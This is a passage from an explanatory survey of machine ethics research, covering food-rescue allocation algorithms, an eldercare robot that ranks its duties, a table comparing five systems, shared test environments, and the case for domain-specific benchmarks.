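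Food Rescue Hero has also said that the tool increased donations to organizations that used to receive few, but gave no figures. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the *WeBuildAI* researchers, still took all its results on food rescue from the 2019 paper.

Another *WeBuildAI* researcher, Alexandros Psomas, helped build a simpler system for a program in Indiana that redirects rejected truckloads of food. Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024) report in *Automating Food Drop* that the system went into use in April 2024. It finds the food bank closest to the driver's starting point and the one closest to the destination, then picks whichever has received less food per person it serves. If that food bank refuses, the system tries another, and a person takes over after five refusals.

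The rule is simple enough for the researchers to prove that no driver travels more than three times the shortest route that passes through a food bank, and that, under certain assumptions about where drivers come from, the shares are very likely to become nearly equal over time. They also proved that no method with a lower limit than three can guarantee much fairness. In a simulation with data for Indiana, drivers traveled only 12% farther than necessary on average. Nobody voted on the rule, but the designers still made a moral choice when they defined fairness as an equal amount of food per food-insecure person.

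### An eldercare robot with several duties

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Vincent Berenz made the moral problem more realistic in another way, by giving a robot more actions to choose from. The eldercare robot they described in 2019 could remind people to take their pills, charge its battery, keep someone company, check on a person who had not moved for a long time, and notify a human overseer. It repeatedly converted what it perceived, such as a low battery or a refused pill, into scores on its duties, ranked the actions using a principle from GenEth, and carried out the best one.

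This robot had to decide repeatedly as circumstances changed, whereas a single dilemma ends once the machine has chosen. Charging the battery now might affect whether it could help someone later. The team demonstrated it in simulation and on a physical NAO. Even so, its designers had chosen what it could perceive, what it could do and which cases the principle should fit. Its moral problem contained less outside data than the food program's, even though the robot moved around in the real world and the food program ran on an ordinary computer.

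### What the attempts have in common

| System | Source of cases | Encoding | Judge | Setting | Main remaining simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METHAD | 69 published clinical cases | Users answer 20 questions | Casebooks and the team's ethicists | Test on held-out cases | Only two options, and no principle of justice |
| Car planner | 2,000 recorded or handwritten traffic scenarios | Automatic | The team's own measures of risk and harm | Simulation | Other road users do not react |
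| Kidney exchange | Eight invented profiles in a simulated pool of patients | Automatic, after researchers chose three attributes | 289 online workers, who set the priorities | Simulation | Two values for each attribute |
| WeBuildAI | 1,760 past donations | Automatic, from the charity's database | Measures of equality, need and distance | Replay of past donations | Recipients never refuse |
| Eldercare robot | Cases written for the project | Automatic, from a short list of perceptions | The project's ethicist | Simulation and one robot | Designers chose everything it could perceive |

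All five systems were built for a single domain. The food program could not advise a doctor, and METHAD could not decide which patient should get a kidney. The researchers used knowledge of the domain to decide which facts their system needed, and often took those facts from existing records. They also gave the systems narrower moral questions. The kidney algorithm considers personal characteristics only when choosing between options with the same number of transplants, and the food program ranks only organizations that can accept the donation.

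Automatic encoding was easiest where someone already measured or recorded the relevant facts, such as a car's speed or donations to a charity. No hospital database has a reliable figure for how much a patient values a longer life over a more comfortable one, so METHAD needs someone to enter that information. This makes realistic tests much easier for some moral questions than others, and may tempt researchers to define a problem by the data they have. The Pittsburgh charity's tool already leaves out food insecurity for lack of consistent data.

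None of the five had an independent panel to judge whether its choices were right. METHAD had answers from casebooks, but its own team supplied some of the other answers. The car, kidney and food projects mostly measured the effects of a chosen set of priorities. Such measurements are useful to a charity that wants to spread donations more evenly, but they don't show whether an even spread should be the goal.

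### Shared test environments

Each of these teams built most of its own test. A shared environment would let several teams try different methods on the same problem. Clément Scheirlinck, Rémy Chaput and Salima Hassas released one in 2023 called Ethical Smart Grid. It simulates a small electricity grid in which agents represent buildings and must meet their needs without taking an unfair share of the energy. It uses a standard interface for reinforcement learning, so other researchers can connect their learning programs without rebuilding the grid. They can also choose among rewards for different values, such as fairness.

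In 2023, Michael Akintunde and colleagues proposed generating test cases automatically. A program could, for example, list every combination of scores for which GenEth's driving principle contradicts itself by ranking each of two actions above the other. The program could find these contradictions without being given the right answers, but it could not determine whether a consistent verdict was morally acceptable, so people would still have to judge a sample of the cases.

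There is little evidence that other researchers have adopted these resources. Machine ethics researchers may make more progress by borrowing established tests from other fields than by asking people to adopt new ones. For example, motion-planning researchers built CommonRoad for their own purposes, and Geisslinger and colleagues could use it to study ethics because a car's path affects other people whether or not anyone labels the problem as moral.

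### Should researchers start with one domain?

Nallur recommends developing ethics and benchmarks for particular domains before attempting a general method, as do Tolmeijer and colleagues. The projects above give this some support. A domain has experts who can notice missing facts, records that show which situations are common, and current practice to compare a system with. Nobody can say what current practice is for moral decisions in general, but *WeBuildAI* could report that its system spread donations more evenly than the staff did.

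Results from one domain may not transfer to another, or even to other cases in the same domain. METHAD's agreement with its ethicists ranged from 92% for refused treatment to 27% for mental health, though only three cases involved mental health. The two food programs dealt with nearly the same problem but defined fairness differently. The Pittsburgh program's definition included sending more food to organizations in greater need, while the Indiana program aimed for equal amounts per food-insecure person. A benchmark based on one definition would penalize a system that followed the other.

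The procedure did transfer. In the Moral Machine, kidney and food projects, researchers asked people to compare pairs of options and estimated their values from the choices. But each project needed new features and new participants, and in Pittsburgh the work took a year. If every domain takes that long, nobody will get to many of them. A machine may also face problems from more than one domain. A care robot that is good at pill reminders may find a resident on the floor, or overhear a relative asking a resident for money.

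This is a good reason not to present domain-specific results as general, but a weak reason to start with a general method, because a method tested only on trolley problems has not been shown to transfer either. With separate benchmarks for clinical advice and food distribution, researchers could develop a method on one, test it on the other, and measure how much worse it did.
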